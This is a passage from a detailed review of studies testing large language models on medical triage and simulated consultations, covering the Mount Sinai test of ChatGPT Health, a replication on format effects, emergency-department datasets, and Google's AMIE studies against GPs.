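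Under-triage harms the patient who follows the advice. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (Xiao, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lists severe asthma, severe pneumonia and blood clots in the lung among the conditions whose treatment it can delay. Over-triage causes the patient worry, lost time and, in some countries, a large bill. It also affects other patients by adding to crowding in emergency departments, which *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) links to delayed care and more triage mistakes by staff. C therefore varies, because a needless visit does little harm when the department is quiet and more when every bed is full.

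A single accuracy figure doesn't show how many of the errors were missed emergencies and how many were needless referrals. Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, point out that half of their test cases were emergencies, so always sending the patient to hospital would have been right 50% of the time and missed no emergencies. Among the 10,000 chatbot users, sending everyone would be right 1% of the time and sending nobody 99% of the time. Error rates for each level of urgency are more useful than overall accuracy because they do not depend on how many emergencies the researchers chose to include.

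### Symptom checkers before language models

Before chatbots, people with a worrying symptom could use symptom checkers, which are websites and apps that ask set questions, list possible conditions and advise where to seek care. Semigran and colleagues published the best-known audit of these tools in 2015. They entered 45 vignettes into 23 symptom checkers, according to *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools*. Fifteen vignettes were emergencies, 15 needed a non-emergency visit and 15 needed only self-care. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* reports that the checkers gave the right triage advice 57% of the time, put the correct diagnosis first 34% of the time and tended to err on the side of caution. Giving the same triage advice for every case would have been right 33% of the time.

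A year later the same researchers compared the checkers with 234 physicians. The physicians worked in internal medicine, family practice or paediatrics, and about half were still in residency or fellowship, according to Fierce Healthcare's *In face-off, human doctors more accurate than symptom checker apps*. They read the patient's history but had no examination findings or test results. *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* reports that they put the correct diagnosis first in 72.1% of cases and among their first three in 84.3%, compared with 34% and 51.2% for the checkers. The comparison measured diagnosis, so it does not show that the physicians would have judged urgency better.

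Progress after that seems to have been slow. *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps* mentions a test of four checkers on eye problems, run in 2018 and repeated in 2020, that found no sign of improvement. Language models now usually beat doctors at diagnosis on written cases, a reversal of the earlier result, but the evidence on triage is more mixed.

### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT that can draw on a user's medical records, on 7 January 2026. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, began testing it two days later and published the results in *Nature Medicine* in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026).

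The study used 30 scenarios, each in two versions. One version contained only the symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as vital signs and blood tests. Three physicians on the team used clinical guidelines to assign each of the 60 vignettes to one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Their independent judgments agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

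The team then varied four details in each vignette: whether the patient was Black or white, whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether a relative or friend played down the symptoms, and whether the message mentioned an obstacle to care, such as having no insurance. With 16 combinations for each of the 60 vignettes, there were 960 messages, and the team sent each one in a new conversation. The message asked ChatGPT Health to rely only on the information given and to reply with a short explanation, a single letter for the level of urgency and a percentage for its confidence. ChatGPT Health had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question first.

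The table covers the 30 vignettes with only one correct level.

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

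Newspapers and medical magazines mostly reported the 51.6% figure, which comes from two conditions, each in two versions. The conditions were a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and ketoacidosis in 5 of 32.

The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using a reliever inhaler four times. In the fuller version, the patient's oxygen was low and carbon dioxide had begun to build up in the blood, a sign that the lungs may soon fail. ChatGPT Health often listed these warning signs in its explanation but advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, on the grounds that the patient could still speak in full sentences. In its incorrect ketoacidosis responses, it generally named the condition correctly but advised that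 a mild case could wait.

One of the journal's referees objected that four vignettes were too few to support a claim about emergencies. The researchers responded by testing four textbook emergencies on 27 January: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the body's main artery. ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that it recognises classic presentations but fails when the danger lies in how the illness is developing. That may be right, but the two original conditions are little evidence for a general rule, and ChatGPT Health handled one of them correctly 84% of the time. Pooling all six emergencies gives 33 misses in 192 responses, or 17%. This is not a real-world rate either, since the researchers chose the four new cases for being classic.

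The same referee noted that the 16 variations rarely changed the answer. Sixteen nearly identical responses to one asthma case therefore give little more information than one response. The number of different cases matters much more than the total of 960 responses.

#### Minor illness, family remarks and the suicide banner

The over-triage figure for minor illness also depends on only four cases: a sore throat with mild fever, harmless extra heartbeats, blood in the urine after exercise, and bright red rectal bleeding in a young adult. ChatGPT Health over-triaged the rectal bleeding in 31 of 32 responses and the sore throat in 13 of 32. Many GPs would want to see even a young patient with rectal bleeding at some point, so part of the 65% reflects a strict reference standard. With only the symptoms, ChatGPT Health over-triaged in 95% of the responses that should have advised staying at home,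 compared with 34% when it also had test results and examination findings.

Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that these patients were unnecessarily advised to take steps such as booking an appointment, but that none were told to go to the emergency room. The extra work would therefore fall mainly on GPs. The 22% over-triage among patients who needed a doctor within 48 hours would add to emergency departments' work, since the only higher triage level was to go there immediately.

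The relative's remark had a smaller effect than many accounts suggest. On vignettes with one correct level, it made no significant difference, and under-triage was slightly lower with the remark (13.4%) than without (17.9%). On vignettes with two acceptable levels, it raised the share of answers that differed from the baseline recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%. Of the 40 answers that differed, with or without the remark, 21 recommended less urgent care and 19 more urgent care. Judging by the published percentages, only about three of the 480 answers to these vignettes fell below the acceptable range. The remark evidently changes what ChatGPT Health recommends in borderline cases, which is undesirable, but the study does not show that the remark makes the advice unsafe.

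Race, sex and obstacles to care made no significant difference, although the study was too small to rule out a meaningful one. The odds of under-triage for Black patients could have been anywhere from half to more than seven times those for white patients. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence did not help identify errors, because it was about the same for right and wrong answers to the same vignette.

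The researchers also tested whether ChatGPT Health displayed its suicide crisis line banner in seven scenarios in which the patient had suicidal thoughts. The banner appeared in 41 of 224 responses. In one scenario, in which the patient had identified a method, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms and in none when the message also contained normal clinical measurements. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior researcher, Girish Nadkarni, called the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The published counts better fit a banner that was unreliable at every risk level. It appeared in 17% of responses to the three highest-risk scenarios, 24% of those to the middle three and 6% of those to the lowest-risk one.

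### OpenAI's reply

An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), the company said it built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and only a limited number of people could use it while safety work continued. The company also says ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment.

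The last point is weak. Ramaswamy and colleagues told the referees that HealthBench, OpenAI's own test of health answers, includes emergency referral as a main theme, so the company evidently expects its models to face emergencies. One referee doubted that many people in a true emergency would consult a chatbot before calling for help. That doubt is probably justified for a stroke, but much less so for an asthma attack that has been slowly getting worse for hours.

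The point about follow-up questions is stronger. Ramaswamy and colleagues argued that their vignettes were complete and well organised, so real patients' messages would probably produce results at least as bad. However, a real patient who leaves out something important can supply it when asked, and the instructions in this test did not allow follow-up questions. Azeem Majeed, a GP and professor at Imperial College London, sided with the researchers, warning in Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* that such tools could falsely reassure people in serious situations.

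### The replication

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested how much of the result came from how the researchers had asked the questions. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work, so they used six general models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They presented the plainest of the 16 variations of each of the 60 vignettes in four formats.

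The first format was the original prompt, word for word. The second kept the original wording but removed the instructions about how to answer, so the model replied in its own words. For the third, the researchers had a language model rewrite each case as a patient might put it, without adding or removing facts, and again let the models reply freely. A physician checked the rewrites and replaced eight that had changed the urgency or the content. The fourth format used the rewritten message but required a single-letter reply. Two language models read the free answers and assigned each one a level.

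| Format | Answers within the acceptable range, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's wording, answer by letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

Format changed overall accuracy by only a few points, and ChatGPT Health's own answers to the same 60 messages had scored 80.0%. However, under-triage on the four emergency vignettes ranged from 17% to 50%. For every miss among the free answers to the patient's wording, the readers had scored the advice as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours".

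Most of that advice was more urgent than the label suggests. For ketoacidosis described by symptoms alone, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones now, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The four-level scale has no level for "today", and the two models that scored the advice had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it. When the models giving advice had to answer the same message with one letter, all 12 answers were "go to the emergency department now".

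Of all the free answers, 60% made the decision depend on something the patient still had to check or report. A physician reviewed 23 of the answers, a sample weighted toward the hardest to score, and rated 20 as safe. The physician often disagreed with the original study about the right level of care, especially for the asthma patient.

#### Why their first study pointed the other way

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that models did better with patient-style messages and free answers (70.1%) than with the exam-like prompt (63.6%). In one test, they gave five models the same asthma case 25 times each and changed only the form of the answer. When the models had to choose a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department, GPT-5.2 chose it 4 times and Gemini 3 Flash 6 times. When answering freely, those three recommended it every time.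 Both Claude models were right every time in either form. An early version of the paper concluded that natural conversation rescues triage, but the researchers have since withdrawn that as a general claim.

They give three reasons for the reversal. First, the first experiment used 17 new scenarios, written by language models under a physician's direction, and some were much more obvious than the originals. The new ketoacidosis patient had gone three days without insulin and was vomiting and breathing fast, whereas the original patient was alert and only mildly nauseous. Second, the experiment removed both the background instructions to the model and the answer format, so it could not isolate the effect of either. Third, someone has to interpret a free-text answer, unlike a letter. A model's answer to an obvious emergency is probably just to go to hospital, which any reader will score correctly.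 In a milder case the model gives conditional advice, which loses detail when a reader reduces it to one level.

#### What the dispute leaves standing

The 52% comes from two conditions, and 28 of the 33 misses come from one asthma patient about whom doctors disagree. It therefore does not show what share of emergencies ChatGPT Health, or AI in general, misses.

The format also does not explain every error. On the fuller version of the asthma case, which included low oxygen and rising carbon dioxide, all six models in the replication chose the emergency department every time when given the original prompt. ChatGPT Health under-triaged the same case in 13 of 16 responses, including its response to that same prompt. Since the prompt and scoring were identical, the more likely explanation is that ChatGPT Health, which ran on the small model GPT-5 mini according to the study log, was worse at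 this case than larger models. However, most models under-triaged the asthma case without measurements in every format, so either they share a weakness or the reference standard was too strict.

The replication did not contradict the finding that minor illness was over-triaged. Over-triage was also somewhat more common than under-triage in the free answers, with 170 judgments against 137.

Both teams tested a single message and a single reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say the most important missing experiment is one in which researchers write the patient's answers in advance, so that a model can ask questions before it decides. Even then, safe advice helps only if the patient follows it, and a test without real users cannot detect whether they do. A worried person might read "get seen today, and go to hospital if your ketones are high" and do neither.

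### Real emergency patients

Emergency departments triage everyone who arrives, so their records can be used to test models on real patients instead of invented cases. Nedos and colleagues used 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki between June 2024 and July 2025. Emergency physicians had assigned each patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Seven models then assigned levels based on the patient's age, symptoms and, if recorded, vital signs.

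No model agreed closely with the physicians. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, ranged from 0.176 for GPT-5 Instant to 0.467 for DeepSeek. The paper gives Claude Sonnet 4's score as 0.467 in one place and 0.402 in another, so its rank near the top is unclear. On average, every model judged patients to be more urgent than the physicians did.

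The models erred in different directions when predicting which patients would need admission. Claude Sonnet 4 identified about 75% of the patients whom the physicians admitted and about 76% of those they sent home. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than 25% of the admitted patients, so following its predictions would have meant sending most of them home. Yet it overestimated patients' urgency on average, which shows that a model can be cautious in triage without being cautious about admission.

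The physicians' triage was the reference standard. They had seen the patients, while the models had only a few typed lines, and nobody followed the patients up to find out who was right. The scores measure agreement with the physicians, so they cannot show that a model's disagreement was a mistake or that a physician's decision was safe.

*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) compared ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 with triage nurses. The study followed 1,505 children who came to an emergency department in Istanbul in spring 2025. A nurse with at least two years' triage experience assessed each child first. A paediatric specialist who did not know the nurse's score then assessed the child, and this second assessment served as the reference standard. The two models received a one-line description of each child with the vital signs.

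| | Nurses | ChatGPT 4o | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same level as the specialist | 53.1% | 76.1% | 47.0% |
| Under-triage | 34.5% | 14.8% | 16.6% |
| Over-triage | 12.4% | 9.1% | 36.3% |
| Critically ill children recognised, out of 129 | 48 | 107 | 126 |

Grok 3 recognised almost every critically ill child, but only 37% of the children it classed as critically ill actually were. ChatGPT 4o missed 19 more critically ill children but raised far fewer false alarms overall. Which model is better depends on how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid missing one critically ill child.

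The most surprising result is that the nurses recognised only 37% of the critically ill children. They did better with children who had a chronic illness, recognising 60%. Part of the gap may arise because the nurses were triaging in a busy department, while the specialists had more time and also examined the children. The researchers did not check whether two specialists would have agreed with each other, and they excluded children who arrived by ambulance or with injuries, so the sample contained none at the most urgent level. Even so, ChatGPT 4o agreed with the specialists much more often than the nurses did, although both models had less information than the nurses. A model that looks mediocre against specialists may therefore still triage better than the nurses who normally do it.

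### Newer models on respiratory and urological cases

Xiao and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 in July 2026 on 150 questions about breathing problems, divided equally between low, moderate and high risk. They took 100 questions from public patient enquiries and wrote the other 50. The models gave free-text answers, which two respiratory physicians scored without knowing which model had written them.

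All three models over-triaged only 5% to 7% of questions. Among the 50 high-risk questions, for which the right advice was to call an ambulance or go to the emergency department at once, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. Most of these answers were one level too low, advising same-day care. ChatGPT-5.5 was more than one level too low in only one case, Gemini 3.5 Flash in three and Grok 4.1 in five. Xiao and colleagues' scale has a separate level for care "today", whereas the ChatGPT Health study had to group same-day advice with a two-day wait.

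They also asked every question twice. The two answers differed by at least two levels of urgency, or between emergency and routine or home care, for two of the 150 questions with ChatGPT-5.5, five with Gemini 3.5 Flash and eight with Grok 4.1. A patient who asks only once would not see this inconsistency.

Cai and colleagues ran a similar test in Chinese in August on 50 vignettes about urological problems, such as a twisted testicle or an infected, blocked kidney. Half were emergencies, and some contained misleading details, such as a patient playing down symptoms or a relative suggesting the wrong explanation. DeepSeek V4, Qwen 3.8-MAX, GPT-5.6 Sol and a Chinese health assistant called Ant Afu sent every emergency to hospital in all three attempts. Kimi 3.0 missed one of the 25 at least once, and Claude Opus 4.8 missed three. Claude never sent a non-emergency to the emergency department,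 so its threshold for sending patients there seems to have been higher than the others'.

The models were much worse at telling patients who needed a routine appointment from those who could stay at home. Depending on the model, they recognised between 52% and 88% of the home-care cases. ChatGPT Health had also struggled with minor illness. The reviewers judged 3% of all answers dangerous, for reasons such as unsafe advice on self-treatment, which can be missed if only the triage level is checked.

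These results are better than the ChatGPT Health study's, but the tests differ too much to show how far the models have improved. Cai and colleagues used three triage levels, with a wide gap between going to hospital now and seeing a doctor at some point, and chose conditions that tend to be easy to recognise. A model is more likely to underestimate the urgency of an asthma attack in a patient who can still talk than that of a twisted testicle.

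The number of emergencies is also small. If a model misses none of 25 different emergencies, its true miss rate for cases of that kind could still be as high as 11%. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 different emergencies without a miss, and repeating the same 25 does not help. Needless referrals remain a problem even if no emergency is missed. GPT-5.6 Sol caught every emergency and kept 96% of the other cases out of hospital. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 users had emergencies, it would send all 100 to hospital along with 396 people who did not need to go, so only about one in five referrals would be necessary.

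### The missing comparison with general practice

None of these triage tests gave its cases to GPs or telephone advice nurses, the people a triage chatbot would most often replace. The Istanbul nurses worked face to face in a hospital. The nearest evidence on GPs is the English cancer vignettes described earlier, in which GPs often did not refer patients who met the threshold. Those decisions concerned suspected cancer, and GPs might do much better with acute illness. Still, the vignette results suggest that urgency ratings that panels base on guidelines are a stricter standard than everyday practice.

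A fair test would put the same cases to GPs, telephone nurses and models and include many minor illnesses, since these make up most calls. It would also let all of them ask questions. A telephone nurse who hears that a patient has used an inhaler four times would ask whether it helped and listen to the patient's breathing during the answer.

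## Simulated consultations with patient actors

In nearly all the triage tests, a model received one message and gave one answer. A GP can ask questions, and medical schools have long tested that skill by having students interview actors who play patients. Google has used the same method to compare GPs with its research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer). In three main studies, published between April 2025 and August 2026, AMIE scored at least as well as the doctors on almost every measure. However, the tests put the doctors at a disadvantage in several ways, and Google ran all three studies.

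### The examination

In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a student holds a series of short consultations with actors, and examiners mark each consultation by the same criteria. Many countries use OSCEs when they license doctors.

In the AMIE studies, clinicians write scenarios that give a patient's symptoms and history, the correct diagnosis and other reasonable diagnoses. An actor learns the part and, in the text-chat studies, consults both AMIE and a GP in random order without knowing which is which. After each conversation, AMIE or the GP fills in a form with a differential diagnosis and a plan. Specialists then score the transcript and the form, also without knowing who produced them. The actor rates the conversation as a patient would, for example on whether the doctor was polite and dealt with their concerns.

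Since AMIE and the GP see the same patient, neither benefits from an easier case. The AI also has to gather information itself, so if it never asks about other medicines, it may never learn that the patient takes a blood thinner. According to the supplement to *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, automated tests have found that general-purpose models diagnose considerably less accurately when they have to collect the information themselves than when they read a finished case.

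An actor can describe the pain of appendicitis but has no inflamed appendix for a doctor to detect, and no illness that gets better or worse afterwards. As with vignettes, the scenario's writer decides the correct answer, and most of the patients are sick. In the first AMIE study, only 10 of the 159 scenarios described patients with no new worrying diagnosis.

### How AMIE conducts a consultation

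AMIE's instructions make it keep running notes on the patient, the possible diagnoses and the information it still lacks. The version that Brodeur and colleagues used in the Boston clinic also kept a draft care plan. AMIE uses these notes to choose its next question. For a patient with chest pain, the possible diagnoses might include a heart attack, acid reflux and a strained muscle, so AMIE could ask whether the pain spreads to the arm, comes on after meals or worsens with movement.

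The conversation has five phases, each with its own instructions:

1. **Intake.** AMIE greets the patient and asks for basic details and the main complaint.
2. **History taking.** It asks questions based on its current differential and the gaps in its information, without following a fixed script.
3. **Diagnostic validation.** It asks questions that could separate the remaining possibilities, then summarises what it has understood and invites the patient to correct it.
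4. **Assessment.** It presents possible diagnoses and next steps. In the clinic it described these as matters to discuss with a clinician.
5. **Wrap-up.** It checks that the patient has understood and answers questions until the patient ends the chat, sometimes revising its assessment.

*Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides the work between two agents, because planning treatment from guidelines takes longer than a patient in a live chat will wait. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions. The dialogue agent talks to the patient, and for each reply it takes a few seconds to plan what to do next, write a draft and revise the draft against a list of criteria.

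The management agent works in the background. It uses up to five queries about the patient to search 627 British guideline documents from NICE and BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians. The collection is too long for the model to read at once, so the agent loads only the best matches, about six documents on average. It drafts four plans in parallel and merges them into one while reading the guidelines. Software forces the output into a fixed structure in which the agent analyses the patient, sets goals and then lists tests and treatments, with references to the guidelines. One run takes about 80 seconds, so the plan can lag a few messages behind the conversation. AMIE makes a final plan when the conversation ends.

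AMIE's developers published a sample plan for an invented patient with a suspected phaeochromocytoma, a rare hormone-producing tumour that raises blood pressure. AMIE proposed measuring blood pressure in both arms, testing for the hormones' breakdown products and referring the patient to an endocrinologist and a surgeon if the tests confirmed the tumour. A referee for *Nature* noticed that it left out genetic testing, and the developers accept that this could have been appropriate.

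### First visits: the 2025 diagnostic study

The first study, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), compared AMIE with 20 GPs on 159 scenarios from Canada, the United Kingdom and India. At the time, AMIE ran on PaLM 2, an older Google model that the developers had trained further on medical data, including conversations in which AI played both doctor and patient.

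AMIE's differential diagnoses were more accurate than the GPs' at every list length from one to ten. Specialists rated AMIE significantly better on 30 of 32 measures, and patient actors did so on 25 of 26. The specialists found no significant difference in the appropriateness of advice to escalate care, the measure closest to triage, or in whether answers contained invented facts.

Tu and colleagues also gave AMIE the transcripts of the GPs' consultations. Its differentials from these were about as accurate as those from its own conversations, and more accurate than the GPs'. The GPs had evidently asked good enough questions, and AMIE did better because it interpreted the answers better, much as language models do with written cases. Both AMIE and the GPs had usually learned enough for an accurate list within the first ten turns. That suggests the actors revealed the important facts fairly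 easily, so the study may not have been a hard test of history taking.

In a separate simulation with AI patients, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate when the patient had poor English. People who struggle to explain themselves to a doctor may therefore also struggle with AMIE.

Google later extended AMIE to read images that patients send. *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) used the same design, in which each actor consulted both AMIE and a GP by chat. It also scored how well AMIE and the GPs described the important findings in the images.

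### Three visits: managing a disease

GPs spend much of their time on patients they have already diagnosed, adjusting treatment as results come in. To test this kind of care, Google compared AMIE with 21 GPs from India and Canada on 100 scenarios, each with three visits. The study, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Saab, Stutz and colleagues, 2026), appeared as a preprint in March 2025 and in *Nature* in June 2026. The scenarios covered 50 conditions, including asthma, urinary tract infection and early Parkinson's disease. Each condition had two scenarios, one of which was harder because the patient gave inconsistent information, had several diseases, or both. The same actor and GP met for all three visits, usually about two days apart, and acted as if the time stated in the scenario had passed. The GPs could consult the same 627 guideline documents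 as AMIE.

The table gives some of the preprint's results, as the share of plans that specialists rated favourably.

| | AMIE | GPs |
|---|---|---|
| Plan appropriate overall, visit 1 | 88% | 74% |
| Treatment precise enough, visit 1 | 94% | 67% |
| Treatment in line with guidelines, visit 1 | 89% | 75% |
| Treatment precise enough, visit 3 | 91% | 70% |
| Treatment in line with guidelines, visit 3 | 93% | 81% |
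| No inappropriate tests, visit 3 | 83% | 86% |

All of these differences except the last are statistically significant. AMIE led on the overall plan at the first visit, but there was no significant difference at later visits. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* gives the published first-visit figures as 95% for AMIE and 72% for the GPs.

Saab and colleagues call AMIE's management reasoning "non-inferior" to the GPs'. The term normally means that a trial has ruled out a shortfall larger than a margin set in advance. The preprint's statistical methods include only tests for differences, with no margin mentioned, so the term seems to mean here that AMIE was not significantly worse on any measure. With 100 scenarios, the study could have missed a small shortfall.

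Specialists and actors rated ten aspects of management, such as explaining the plan and adjusting it over time. AMIE and the GP usually tied in about half the cases. AMIE did better in about 42% and the GP in about 8%.

The researchers also created RxQA, a test of 600 multiple-choice questions about medicines, each with four options. With access to the drug information, AMIE answered 65.3% correctly and GPs 57.0%. Without it, the scores were 51.7% and 43.8%. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the model AMIE ran on at the time, drafted the questions, and the team kept only those the model could answer with the drug information but not without it. This selection probably raised AMIE's score with the information and lowered its score without it. Pharmacists later revised the questions and chose the correct answers, which reduces this bias.

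### Video consultations and guided examination

Few GPs consult by live text chat. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, gave AMIE a voice and access to the patient's camera. A version that could see and hear, reported in May 2026, took an average of 21.4 seconds to reply and did not match physicians. The August version took 2.6 seconds because it divided the work between three agents running at the same time:

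- The **Talker** speaks with the patient. To reply quickly it does little reasoning and looks at only the last five seconds of video.
- The **Planner** keeps the patient summary, the differential and a list of goals, such as finding out when the chest pain began or asking the patient to move a shoulder.
- The **Perception agent** studies longer stretches of sound and video and records what it notices. If the patient gives a dry cough at the start, the note is still there when the Talker needs it.

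Fifteen actors played 100 scenarios, each with AMIE on video, with AMIE by text and with one of ten American GPs on video. Another 20 GPs scored the consultations, partly using a 20-point checklist written for each scenario.

| | AMIE on video | GPs on video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 91% | 77% |
| Correct diagnosis in first three | 98% | 90% |
| Checklist, overall | 83% | 68% |
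| Checklist, history taking | 86% | 78% |
| Checklist, treatment planning | 79% | 67% |
| Guiding a physical examination | 72% | 39% |

The difference in the first three diagnoses was not significant. Consultations took about nine minutes with either AMIE or a GP.

AMIE's largest lead was in guided examination, in which the patient carries out the steps while the clinician watches. In one consultation, AMIE had an actor do a pronator drift test. The patient stretches out both arms with the palms up and closes their eyes. If one arm sinks and turns inward, the cause may be a problem in the brain, such as damage from a stroke. The GPs tended to ask more questions instead, which Nagda and colleagues attributed to a habit of leaving examinations for in-person visits.

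The extra examinations probably did little good. AMIE's text version, which could not see the patient, made diagnoses about as accurate as the video version's. Nagda and colleagues suggest that diagnostic scores on these scenarios were already close to the maximum, and that a history alone leads to the right diagnosis for most outpatients. They had also not written the scenarios to be impossible to diagnose by text. The GPs may therefore have used their nine minutes sensibly by favouring questions, even though this lowered their scores. Guided examination should matter more when what the patient says conflicts with what the camera shows, but the study had few ways to test that.

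AMIE also made mistakes in the examinations. One actor moved the left knee instead of the right, and AMIE did not notice. In Google's automated tests on short clips, it scored 3% on nystagmus (rapid involuntary eye movements), 24% on tremor and 29% on reading the patient's mood. A GP might suspect a neurological disease or depression from these signs. In some consultations AMIE did not tell the patient which red flags to watch for, which is part of safety-netting.

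The scorers gave AMIE higher marks than the GPs for empathy, 82% to 71%. The actors leaned towards the GPs for rapport and partnership, although the difference was not significant. Google's announcement, *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026), instead states that the actors rated AMIE favourably on rapport compared with the GPs. The paper's account is more reliable because it reports the comparison in detail.

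### When a newer model needs less help

*Nature*'s referees asked how much of AMIE's performance in the disease-management study came from its design and how much from the underlying model. In response, Google's researchers reran the study entirely with AI. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the patients in all 100 scenarios and marked the results, while different combinations of model and design played the doctors. The table shows the share of 300 simulated visits that received a favourable mark. "Full design" means the step-by-step replies plus the management agent, and "basic prompt" means the model with simple instructions. The middle column shows the system that the human actors had consulted, which ran on a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash with extra medical training.

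| | Gemini 1.5 Flash, basic prompt | Gemini 1.5 Flash, full design | AMIE as tested with actors | Gemini 2.5 Flash, basic prompt | Gemini 2.5 Flash, full design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about family history | 64.3% | 84.7% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Monitors and adjusts the plan | 67.0% | 82.3% | 73.0% | 91.3% | 96.3% |
| Finds the probable diagnosis | 87.7% | 91.3% | 91.7% | 96.0% | 95.3% |
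| Plan appropriate | 77.7% | 79.0% | 72.3% | 95.0% | 93.7% |

The full design raised the older model's score on family history by 20 points and the newer model's by less than 2. Gemini 2.5 Flash with a basic prompt beat the complete AMIE on all four measures. The extra medical training improved history taking but made the plans worse. Results on the medicines test were similar. On the American questions, with the drug information available, plain Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.7% and GPT-5 scored 76.3%, the same as AMIE running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. One referee asked whether newer base models had already "supplanted" AMIE.

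The marking may be biased, because the marker was the same model as one of the AI doctors and language models tend to favour their own writing. The simpler version also scored 95%, which left little room for a better design to show a benefit. Even so, the gap between the older and newer models is large enough that developers selling a specialised medical system should have to show that it beats the best current general model given simple instructions. Otherwise, a hospital that buys a system built around a 2024 model may get something worse than an ordinary chatbot.

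Some of the added structure remains useful. References to guidelines let a clinician check where a recommendation came from, which a higher average score does not. Splitting the work among agents also still helps when the AI has to answer within seconds. In the video system, which used Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, adding the other two agents to the Talker raised the score on short clips from 42% to 59%. The version of AMIE tested in the *Nature* study ran on a model at least two generations old, so the study probably understates what a current model could do in the same examination.

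### Was it a fair test of the doctors?

Text chat hid the patient from the GPs and also favoured whoever could type long, well-organised replies fastest. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's longer answers may have raised its empathy scores, and that two practice sessions may have been too few for doctors new to text chat. The video study removed much of this disadvantage. GPs could see and hear the patient but still scored lower on the checklist (68%) than AMIE did using only text (75%). Text chat therefore can't explain all of AMIE's lead, though the GPs had to keep their cameras off, which may have hurt their rapport with patients.

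With the move to video, the actors and scorers could often identify AMIE as the AI by its synthetic voice, and they may have marked it more generously or more harshly as a result.

The actors gave tidier answers than many patients would. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to presentation of two new medical AI models*, Dominic Oliver, a psychiatry researcher at Oxford who has received consultancy fees from Google DeepMind, points out that actors know the truth about their condition, whereas patients may not recognise which symptoms matter or even that something is a symptom. Some of the disease-management scenarios included patients who gave inconsistent information, but the scenario writers had still decided what was true. The video study left out skin conditions and anything else an actor cannot imitate, and it had too few older actors for diseases common in old age. Patients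 may also describe their symptoms less well to an AI, as people did in research cited by Nagda and colleagues when they thought they were talking to a chatbot.

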